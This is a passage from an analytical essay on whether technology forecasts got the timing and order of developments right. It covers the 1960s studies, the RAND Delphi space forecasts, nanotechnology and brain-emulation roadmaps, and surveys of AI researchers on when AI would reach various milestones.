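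Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list, which is a little ambiguous. Muehlhauser inferred a clearer figure from their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so each innovation on the main list should have had a probability above 83 percent, but fewer than half arrived. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

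It is harder to say whether 45 percent was a poor score, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were. Without that baseline, we can't tell how difficult the predictions were, and a forecaster can score 100 percent by predicting only what everyone already expects.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts over shorter periods did better, as did those from quantitative methods. But expert forecasts had the largest number of predicted events that actually happened. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

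They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. But this comparison leaves out events that still haven't happened, because nobody can measure their timing error, and forecasts of those events are the most likely to have been much too early. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling describes a study that later asked contributors to a 1969 forecast to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

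Forecasts of military technology had the highest success rate. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Experts rated each statement's accuracy, and the average rating was 0.76. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) put the accuracy at 76 percent or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined.

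### Why the success rates differ

The average accuracy of 0.76 includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that 76 percent of the forecasts came true. If judges think that each of ten forecasts was about three-quarters right, the average is 0.75, but an all-or-nothing rule might pass none of them. Military forecasters also have an advantage that Kahn and Wiener lacked. Weapons can take decades to develop, so some of the equipment of 2020 was probably already in the laboratory in the 1990s, and armed forces fund the technologies they expect to need. Kott and Perconti both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory and recommend such forecasts to research managers, so they are not disinterested, though that isn't a reason to dismiss their result.

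The choice of subject affects the score at least as much as the marking does. About 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computing and communications were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in each of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, materials and biotechnology. If 15 of the 100 forecasts had been about computing, the other 85 would have averaged about 39 percent. If the same people had then made half their forecasts about computing, they would have scored about 60 percent instead of 45, with no improvement in their foresight.

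The other studies found a similar pattern. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but they could not explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti found a large difference in accuracy between forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information and forecasts about technologies meant to have physical effects.

One likely explanation, which Albright raises as a question, is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose an application needs 1,000 times more computing than people can afford today, and the cost of computing halves every two years. After ten halvings, or 20 years, computing will be 1,024 times cheaper and the application will be affordable. A forecaster can do this calculation without knowing who will make the chips or how. Fusion power and hibernation had no comparable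 trend. But computing forecasts may also have been easier to satisfy, because computers have so many uses that some product will usually match a loose description.

Apart from AI, most technologies that people fear as existential risks have mainly physical effects, so the lower success rates are more relevant to them.

All of these studies score forecasts one at a time. A forecaster who expects A, then B, then C could get every date wrong but the order right, or predict all three events correctly without knowing that one depended on another. Stepping-stone reasoning relies on getting the order right, which has to be tested separately.

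### What RAND's experts expected in 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) was the first published study to use the Delphi method, which questions experts in rounds. Its forecasts are suitable for comparison with what happened because the experts dated well over a hundred developments. Six panels, covering science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, each answered four questionnaires. Of the 82 participants, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The participants estimated the year by which each development had an even chance of happening, and the report gives the median of their answers.

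In what he calls a cursory review of these forecasts, in *The Delphi Method* (2016), Gordon lists 13 that were on target, including organ transplants, artificial organs and synthetic proteins, and five big misses, including fusion power, limited weather control and a landing on Mars. These counts don't give a success rate, because he picked the examples himself and reworded some in ways that made them easier to fulfill. The panel had forecast "reliable weather forecasts", but Gordon lists "more reliable" ones. The panel had expected lasers in both the X-ray and gamma-ray regions, but Gordon mentions only X-rays. The panel also gave a median date of 1970 for effective oral contraception or some other simple, inexpensive method, although the contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960.

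The dates also depended heavily on the wording. In the second round, the science panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs to control personality was 2050. After Gordon and Helmer rephrased the item, the median moved to 2000 and then to 1983. They thought the clearer wording had probably narrowed the range of answers, but were less sure why the median had moved. Whatever the reason, a forecast that shifts by 67 years within a few months is not very informative about the date.

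Some of the misses were on developments that the panels probably thought very likely to have happened by now. Several panels also gave the year by which they were 90 percent confident of each development, which was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year they gave for an even chance. The median for fusion power was 1986, or 22 years ahead, so the same ratio implies 90 percent confidence by about 2004. It implies 2011 for limited weather control and 2018 for general immunisation against bacteria and viruses. None of the three happened by its date. Well-calibrated experts would also miss some of their 90 percent dates, and these examples were chosen because they failed, but the errors are large.

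The population panel erred in the opposite direction. Its forecast was well below a simple extrapolation of past growth. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. It did not expect 8 billion until 2100, and Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, notes that the world had nearly reached that figure 80 years early.

### Did spaceflight follow the predicted order?

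The space panel's forecasts are the easiest to test for order, because launches and landings have exact dates. Gordon and Helmer list 48 developments by median forecast date. The table below includes every item that names a specific achievement, has since happened, and can be dated without much argument. It leaves out "increased use" of weather satellites, which is a matter of degree, and reusable boosters, which arrived in 1981 or 2017 depending on what counts as one.

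| Place on the list | Development | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soviet rendezvous in orbit | October 1967 (Kosmos 186 and 188) |
| 2 | American rendezvous in orbit | December 1965 (Gemini 6A and 7) |
| 4 | Uncrewed inspection and destruction of satellites | November 1968 (Soviet interceptor test) |
| 6 | Global satellite communication | July 1969 (Intelsat) |
| 7 | American crewed flight past the Moon | December 1968 (Apollo 8) |
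| 8 | Crewed Moon landing and return | July 1969 (Apollo 11) |
| 10 | Lasers ready for space communication | November 2016 (European Data Relay System) |
| 17 | Reusable, manoeuvrable orbiting spacecraft | 1981 (Space Shuttle) |
| 25 | Probe leaving the solar system | August 2012 (Voyager 1) |
| 31 | Pluto fly-by | July 2015 (New Horizons) |

Ten developments make 45 pairs, and 40 of them (89 percent) came in the predicted order, compared with about half if the order had been random. The five exceptions were that the Americans achieved a rendezvous before the Soviets, Apollo 8 flew before Intelsat covered the globe, and laser communication arrived after three developments it was predicted to precede. The panel may have meant a crewed Pluto fly-by, but the share is still 89 percent without that item.

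Most of this accuracy comes from telling the near future from the distant future. Six of the ten developments happened by 1969, and all six came before the other four, as predicted, which accounts for 24 of the 40 correct pairs. Among the six early developments, 13 of 15 pairs were in order, but many of these projects were already under way. Gordon and Helmer attributed the panel's close agreement about the next 15 years to the firm timetable of the space programmes. Among the four later developments, three of the six pairs were in order, which is what guessing would give, though four developments are too few to prove much.

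The test so far also omits developments that never happened. Before the Pluto fly-by, the panel placed seven crewed voyages and bases that nobody has yet achieved: a Soviet flight past the Moon, a temporary and a permanent base there, a fly-by of Mars and Venus, a landing on Mars, a base on Mars, and a landing on Jupiter's moons. Comparing these with each of the ten developments in the table adds 70 pairs, of which 18 are in the wrong order. The overall share of pairs in the right order falls to 80 percent.

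The forecast dates were much less accurate than the forecast order. The median forecasts implied a permanent Moon base and crewed fly-bys of Mars and Venus by 1984, and a Mars landing by 2000. These dates must have looked cautious in July 1969, when the hardest step so far had just happened on schedule. But the Moon landing led to none of these, because the United States had won its race with the Soviet Union and neither country was willing to pay for the next step. Robots could also do much of the exploring, which left little reason to pay for sending people. Gordon gives this argument as an example of why a panel member might expect a late Mars landing. A map of technical prerequisites would have shown how to reach Mars, but not that countries would lack a reason to go.

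### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler laid out the steps to a feared technology. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he argued that people would learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, and could use them as parts of molecular machines. Cells already contain such machines, like the ribosome, which builds proteins from genetic instructions. The first designed machines could then build better ones from tougher materials. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described the endpoint, an "assembler" that would position reactive molecules precisely enough to build almost any stable structure, including copies of itself. He warned that self-copying machines could spread out of control and destroy life on Earth, or be used as weapons.

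Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. The engineer chooses a device that nobody has the tools to build but that known physics can describe, makes pessimistic assumptions, and leaves wide safety margins. If the device still works on paper, it gives a lower bound on what is possible, since better designs presumably exist. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used similar reasoning in 1903, 54 years before Sputnik, when he calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applied the method to gears, bearings and computers made of diamond-like solids.

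The method is good at determining whether physical law permits a device. It can't show that there is a way to build the first one, because the designer can assume tools that don't exist. It also protects only against failures the designer thinks of. For example, a wide margin on a part's strength doesn't help if the part reacts with an adjacent part.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley attacked the scheme on this ground. He argued that a tiny mechanical arm would need many "fingers" to control a chemical reaction, that there would be no room for them, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes need no fingers. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only the sorts of things living cells make, not steel or silicon. Neither persuaded the other, but their argument showed that the weak point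 in the route is the step from soft machines that work in water to hard machines that work without it.

In a 2006 review, the US National Research Council said that the speed, error rates and efficiency of molecular manufacturing could not be reliably predicted, and neither could the best research path towards it. The council did not declare the technology impossible, and recommended funding work that could produce experimental demonstrations. In 2007 Battelle, a research organisation, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published a roadmap that again started from biological molecules. It proposed using DNA and proteins as frameworks to hold other components in exact positions, and moving gradually to machines that make more capable machines.

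The first step, designing proteins, has been achieved. In 1988 William DeGrado's group reported a protein designed from scratch that folded into a bundle of four helices. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory made one with a shape unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Drexler had also argued in 1981 that designing a protein would be easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because a designer can choose a sequence that folds dependably. Designed proteins did come first, and accurate prediction of how most natural proteins fold followed only in 2020, with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.

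Chemists have partly achieved the second step. They have built molecular motors, switches and shuttles, and three of them won the Nobel Prize in 2016 for this work. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a track, picks up three amino acids in order and joins them together. The molecule is recognisably a machine that builds other molecules, but each one makes a single short chain, whereas a ribosome makes chains of hundreds of amino acids and then starts again. Nobody has taken the third step, from such machines to ones that build with tough solids, or built an assembler.

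Another apparent stepping stone led to almost no further progress. In 1989 researchers at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. This showed that people could place individual atoms, but moving them one at a time with a large instrument is far too slow for manufacturing, and the demonstration did not lead to a smaller machine that could place atoms itself.

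Protein design has prospered because designed proteins can become profitable medicines. South Korea, for example, approved a Covid vaccine built on a designed protein particle in 2022. The next step towards assemblers has no such commercial reward, since a slow and unreliable machine for building with hard materials would have to compete with ordinary chemistry. Drexler's route may therefore lack the useful intermediate steps on which Arthur and Polak's simulated circuits depended. That would explain why 45 years have brought progress on the first part of the route but very little on the last, but so would Smalley's view that the last part is impossible.

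The machines that people feared are also no longer the ones engineers would want to build. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that copy themselves in the wild. A factory whose parts were fixed in place and relied on outside supplies could make more factories, and would be simpler and more efficient. Someone would then have to build runaway replicators deliberately. If they are right, progress towards useful nanotechnology is weaker evidence of approaching catastrophe than *Engines of Creation* suggested, although deliberate misuse would remain a danger.

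### Brain emulation

Brain emulation also has a published roadmap, which Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008. It describes three requirements. Microscopes would image thin slices of the brain (scanning), software would trace the wiring (translation), and a computer would simulate the parts (computing). This route is attractive because nobody would have to understand how the brain produces thought.

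Progress on the three requirements has been uneven. The computing power required depends on how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations a second if modelling each neuron's signals is enough, 10^22 if the electrical behaviour within each neuron matters, and 10^25 if its chemistry matters too. The supercomputer Frontier reached 10^18 in 2022. That is arguably enough for the simplest kind of emulation, but the most detailed kind would need ten million times as much.

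Scanning has progressed to larger and larger samples. Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986. Researchers published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, in 2024. In 2025 a large American project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which revisits the 2008 roadmap, puts the cost of mapping at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish, down from about $16,500 for the worm. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

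Translation has turned out to be the least tractable of the three. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but reveals little about how strongly they affect one another or how chemicals spreading through the brain change their behaviour. The worm is the clearest example of this difficulty. Its wiring was mapped 40 years ago, and a laptop could easily run a simulation of its nervous system, but no simulation reproduces the full range of its behaviour. Work on the fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated its brain using the wiring diagram and very simple model neurons, and correctly predicted which neurons take part when a fly tastes sugar and begins to feed. But this is a single behaviour with a fairly direct path from sense to muscle, so the result doesn't show that wiring is enough to simulate memory or learning.

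The 2025 report gives recording activity in living brains as much weight as mapping and simulation. Without such recordings, researchers can't set a model's unknown values or check whether it behaves like the original brain. Recording was not one of the three headings in the 2008 roadmap, so readers could easily have missed a step that now looks essential.

Bostrom's main worry about emulation was that work on it might produce neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI first. *Superintelligence 27*, a later part of the reading guide to his book, explains why the order seemed important. Emulations might be safer than AI because people would understand their performance better, they might inherit human values, and the transition to them might be slower. But each advantage was doubtful, and even if emulations came first, a second transition to AI would probably follow. Promoting emulation therefore made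 most sense for people who were pessimistic about controlling AI and not very worried about neuromorphic AI.

Neither emulation nor AI derived from it came first. Today's large language models use artificial neurons that descend from a simplified 1943 model of the neuron, so neuroscience contributed something to them, but their developers improved them mainly with more data and computing power and did not need brain scans. The forecast of coupling was about what would happen if people pushed hard for emulation, which they never did, so events have not really tested it. Bostrom came closer to what happened when he argued, in the same chapter of his book, that more powerful hardware would reduce the understanding needed to build machine intelligence and make brute-force methods more likely.

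Emulation and AI did turn out to be linked, but so far AI has mostly helped emulation rather than the reverse. Neural networks now trace neurons through millions of microscope images, and people correct the mistakes. Tracing the fly's brain entirely by hand would have taken far too long. The important arrow on a map drawn in 2008 would have run from emulation to AI, but a map drawn now would also need an arrow from AI to emulation.

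## Did AI systems gain abilities in the order people expected?

Researchers have been predicting what computers would learn to do, and in what order, since the 1950s. Most based their predictions on what people find difficult, or on which human abilities seem to depend on others. Many of these predictions can now be checked against what happened.

### Chess without general intelligence

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted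 to talk about poetry.

These expectations came from how people play chess. A master recognises patterns, makes plans and learns from defeats, and those abilities are useful for many other tasks. Computers were far too slow to try every possibility instead. The Computer History Museum recounts that Claude Shannon suggested using human knowledge of the game to discard most moves early, and that Newell and Simon proposed giving programs rules of thumb like the ones people use.

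Search worked once computers were fast enough. A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each line and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. With about 35 legal moves a turn, looking 14 half-moves ahead means about 35^14, or 4 × 10^21, positions. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so checking them all would have taken about 650,000 years. But a program can drop a move as soon as it finds a reply that refutes it. If it always tries the strongest moves first, the number falls to about 10^11, which Deep Blue could examine in roughly ten minutes, and further shortcuts saved more time.

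Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), it had 256 chips wired for chess, a large store of openings and endings, and scoring rules that its engineers had tuned with grandmasters. Moravec estimated that it had about 3,000 times as much computing power for chess as for anything else. The AI pioneer John McCarthy said that such programs substitute "large amounts of computation for understanding" (quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*).

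In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by a narrow route other than brute force. It learned by playing against itself, judged positions with a neural network, and examined only tens of thousands of them a second. Its play was arguably closer to a human master's, but it could still only play board games. Master-level chess therefore doesn't require general intelligence, even though humans use it to reach that level. Anyone who treated master-level chess as a warning sign of human-level AI would have had a false alarm in 1997.

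### Moravec's landscape

Moravec proposed a different order. He imagined rising computer power slowly flooding a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People find the peak abilities easy because evolution has refined them over a long period in which they mattered for survival, so their apparent ease is a poor guide to how hard they are to build. Moravec thought the water had reached the foothills by 1998 and would cover the peaks within another half century.

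The beginning and end of this order have held up well. Machines mastered arithmetic first and chess much later, and they are still clumsy at housework. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for over twenty years, but no household robot can yet do the general work of a human cleaner.

AI did not progress toward all the peaks at the same pace, though. Language models could hold a conversation on almost any subject by 2022. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted by text with both a person and GPT-4.5, a model told to act like a particular kind of person. They picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Text conversation is only part of social interaction, but machines clearly became good at that part long before they could tidy a kitchen.

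"Theorem proving" covers too much to be a single step. In 1996, a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that had been open for sixty years. This happened just before Deep Blue's victory at chess, which is the order the landscape implied. But AI systems did not start settling the most famous open problems in mathematics until thirty years later.

The familiar drawing of Moravec's landscape with labels for translation, art and programming comes from Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*; Moravec did not place them there himself. Translation was one of the first uses people expected. After a 1954 demonstration, its organisers thought machines might translate well within three to five years, but good general translation took about sixty. Image generators became widely popular in 2022. Programming assistants spread from 2021, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.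 Moravec's rule doesn't clearly predict when any of these should have arrived, because it is hard to say how long art or language has mattered for survival. The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made a clearer prediction in 2013, when they named creativity, social intelligence and physical manipulation as the main obstacles to automating jobs. AI has advanced much faster on the first two than on the third.

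### What AI researchers predicted

The best records of the order people expected are three surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers about 32 milestones. Grace repeated the questions with 738 researchers in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which repeated the questions and added seven milestones. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not it chose to.

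The table gives the year by which respondents thought each milestone had an even chance of being feasible.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | Later than 2022; robots folded clothes in 2024, but slowly |
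| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2022 or 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 |
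| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | Not asked | Not asked | 2040 | Not yet |

The 2022 figures come from the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and are not strictly comparable with the others. They are median answers to the question "in what year?", whereas the other columns also include answers to "how likely is it by a given year?", which tends to produce later dates. This is probably why the forecast for new theorems seems to move from 2037 to 2045 within a year. Grace and colleagues found that it moved by only about a month on the "in what year?" question alone.

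Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. As Field and colleagues note, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student had scored 90.

Research results followed within a year. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. The conjecture dates from 2002 and implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is intractable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November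 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It was one of the Millennium Prize problems the survey gave as examples.

### Wrong dates and wrong order

In these results, respondents were mostly wrong about timing. In 2016 they expected AI to write simple Python code first, then history essays, then to master the Putnam contest and produce publishable theorems. The expected order of the first two reverses if we use only the answers to "in what year?" The four milestones came in the expected order, but in about 5 years instead of 35. Respondents in 2023 had already used ChatGPT, but their forecast for famous unsolved problems was still 24 years too late, as the first proof came three years after the survey.

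Respondents wrongly expected some physical tasks to come before intellectual ones. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry before they could write simple code or school essays, but the reverse happened. In 2023 they expected a robot to wire a house five years before AI could routinely prove publishable theorems, and ten years before it could solve a famous problem. AI has now done both kinds of mathematics, but no robot has wired a house. A policy-maker who trusted this order would have waited for capable robots as a sign that AI was close to original mathematics.

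Early scores for the 2016 survey looked good. Patrick Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine implied by the experts' probabilities. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave a worse score, 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest.

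That comparison is too easy, and the use of a single shuffle is only part of the problem. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which, and so gave every milestone a 28 percent chance, would have scored about 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Levermore's habit of rounding probabilities down probably made the experts look a little worse, but nearly all their accuracy still came from predicting the number of successes, and very little from predicting the order.

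The 2022 survey did worse on both counts. By Alexander's scoring, nine milestones had happened, all earlier than the experts predicted, and some before the survey began. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 for an AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Judges decided that ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey, met five milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order of the milestones. Nine milestones are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but there is little sign that respondents could predict the order.

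Alexander suspects that many respondents didn't work out a date but chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as always putting fairly hard tasks five or ten years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, which would mean respondents kept to the same date, and six years, which would mean they kept to the same number of years away. In the version of the later surveys published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 milestones with the 2016 answers and found that 15 had moved later, while AI was advancing unusually fast.

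### Milestones that are hard to score

Some of these results depend on who is scoring. Alexander counts the history essay as achieved in 2023, but Levermore judged in February of that year that it had not been. Alexander's tables also differ on whether AI could turn a short video into a three-dimensional model of the scene, with one giving 2021 and the other listing it as still to come.

Small conditions can also decide whether a milestone counts as feasible. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at the strategy game StarCraft 2 in 2019, but it received information directly from the game. The survey's milestone required a system to win half its games against the very best players using only video of the screen. The mathematics milestone requires a system to work "routinely and autonomously" and to choose its own theorems. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai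 Song published a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, while they verified, simplified and clarified them. That seems close enough to count as feasible, but a strict judge could disagree.

Angry Birds may come last in the order more because of a lack of interest than because it is difficult. The milestone requires only that a leading laboratory could succeed within a year if it tried, but such laboratories have little reason to try. Laundry is better evidence, because several well-funded companies have been trying to build robots that fold it.

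### Did the 2021 canaries give a warning?

Cremer and Whittlestone proposed their canaries in 2021, after large language models existed but before most people had used one. If they were right, each canary should appear before the abilities they expected to depend on it.

The first was a way to represent things that allows "variable binding", which means keeping track of which value belongs in which place. For example, a reader of "Ann paid Bo and Cy paid Di" has to remember who paid whom. Cremer and Whittlestone thought this ability underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Language models were writing largely grammatical text by 2019, although nobody had built in a separate mechanism for binding.

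In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that several language models had learned a binding mechanism, which attaches matching internal tags to a name and to the facts about it. When they swapped the tags, the models mixed up the facts as expected. The arrow from binding to grammar may therefore be correct, but it failed as a warning because researchers found the mechanism years after the models had mastered grammar. Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted "disentangled" representations, which keep different features separate. Language models seem to manage without much of this separation, since they often store many features in overlapping patterns.

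Flexible memory, the second canary, was supposed to let a system keep learning and revise what it knew. The language models of the early 2020s did not normally update their internal settings while people used them. Developers worked around this by letting models read very long documents, search databases and keep notes. A model that finds a correction in its notes can revise an answer without learning anything permanently. Continual learning may still require flexible memory, as the map indicates, but AI systems learned to program and prove theorems without either.

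The third canary, the use of concepts that are not visible in a scene, was supposed to lead to reasoning about causes. The distinction between visible and invisible concepts was almost irrelevant for language models, because they learned from text, which is full of words for numbers, intentions and causes. In tests by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75 percent of a set of problems about characters with false beliefs. But Tomer Ullman found that trivial changes to such problems could make an earlier model fail. It is not clear what test result would show that a model had inferred an intention rather than learned how people write about intentions, so nobody can say exactly when AI systems gained this ability.

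None of the three gave a useful warning, because training a model to predict text improved many abilities together. This only partly tests the method, since no panel drew the arrows. A panel might have drawn better ones, but it would probably have started from a similar list of human-like skills.

Cremer and Whittlestone give past examples of a different kind of step. They say that neural networks with many layers, and the standard procedure for training them, arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech transcription. These are engineering methods, and people could have put them on a map without deciding what human intelligence consists of.

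### Did forecasts of inputs do better?

One could argue that forecasters should have tracked what goes into AI systems, such as computing power, instead of listing human skills, and Moravec's paper supports this. He estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^14 computer instructions a second, and predicted that $1,000 would buy this much power in the 2020s. In 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could do about 0.8 × 10^14 basic calculations a second, and several times more at lower precision. Instructions and calculations are not quite the same unit, but the forecast was impressive for one made 24 years ahead.

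Forecasts of training loss have also done well at times. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But this trend can break. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas the standard formulas implied a slowdown.

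The comparison also makes input forecasts look better than they are, because inputs are easier to predict than the abilities they lead to. Moravec was right about the price of computing, but he expected cheaper computing to make humanlike robots possible, and they have not arrived. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain is also open to dispute. It is a ten-thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate for brain emulation, because Moravec assumed efficient programs that would not have to simulate individual neurons.

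Loss is just as hard to translate into abilities. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time. It completes about 1 percent of such proofs (0.8^20). If training raises its reliability to 95 percent a step, it completes 36 percent. Someone who predicted the improvement per step could still be surprised by how many more proofs the model completes, unless they had thought about how many steps a proof takes and whether the model can catch its own mistakes.

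Many AI researchers already believed that inputs such as computing power mattered to AI progress. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked them to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold over a period instead of 20-fold. The median respondent thought this would have removed 60 percent of the progress in AI, and that halving the number of researchers would have removed only 25 percent. Few respondents can have gone on to ask which individual milestones cheaper computing would help most.

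### Which steps belong on the map?

Computing power speeds up progress on an ability only if there is something to train on. Text and code are abundant, and computers can check many programs and formal proofs, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Robots have far less data to learn from, and each physical attempt takes time and can break something. Epoch AI adds that the brain is much better than AI at some tasks but not at others. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do.

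The availability of data and feedback explains the order in the table better than how hard each task is for people. It accounts for code and mathematics coming before laundry and wiring. It also explains why conversation came before hand-eye coordination, which Moravec's landscape does not. But such an explanation is easy to find once the order is known. It would deserve more confidence if people used it to predict the next few abilities correctly.

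A map for AI should therefore include computing power, training data, automatic ways of checking results and new training methods. It should also include direct measurements of how well models perform the tasks that matter, because the inputs alone don't show when a model will be able to do them. Human-like faculties such as flexible memory belong on the map only if someone can say how to test for them and why no other route would work.

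Some researchers already forecast in terms of tasks. Seventeen of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually does research. One said that a model that is really good at coding is already almost very good at AI research. The 2016 respondents, by contrast, thought a machine could replace a surgeon within about 30 to 50 years, depending on where they had studied, but that replacing an AI researcher would take 80 to 124 years.

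## Why are steps missed or misjudged?

Forecasters can miss an important step, as almost every physicist missed fission before the end of 1938. They can also overestimate how much progress a step represents, as people did when they expected a champion-level chess program to be close to general intelligence. These are opposite errors, so correcting for one can make the other worse.

### Steps that don't look like the goal

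In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that people often miss the steps to an ambitious goal because those steps seldom resemble it. Anyone who picks each step by how close it seems to the goal will pass over the ones they need. One of their examples is the vacuum tube, which engineers developed in the early twentieth century to detect and amplify radio signals, with no thought of computers. ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, used about 18,000 vacuum tubes as fast switches.

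Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary program scored the networks and bred new ones from the highest scorers, with random changes. In the goal-directed version, a network's score depended on how close to the goal its robot finished. In the other version, called novelty search, the score depended instead on how far the robot finished from where earlier robots had finished.

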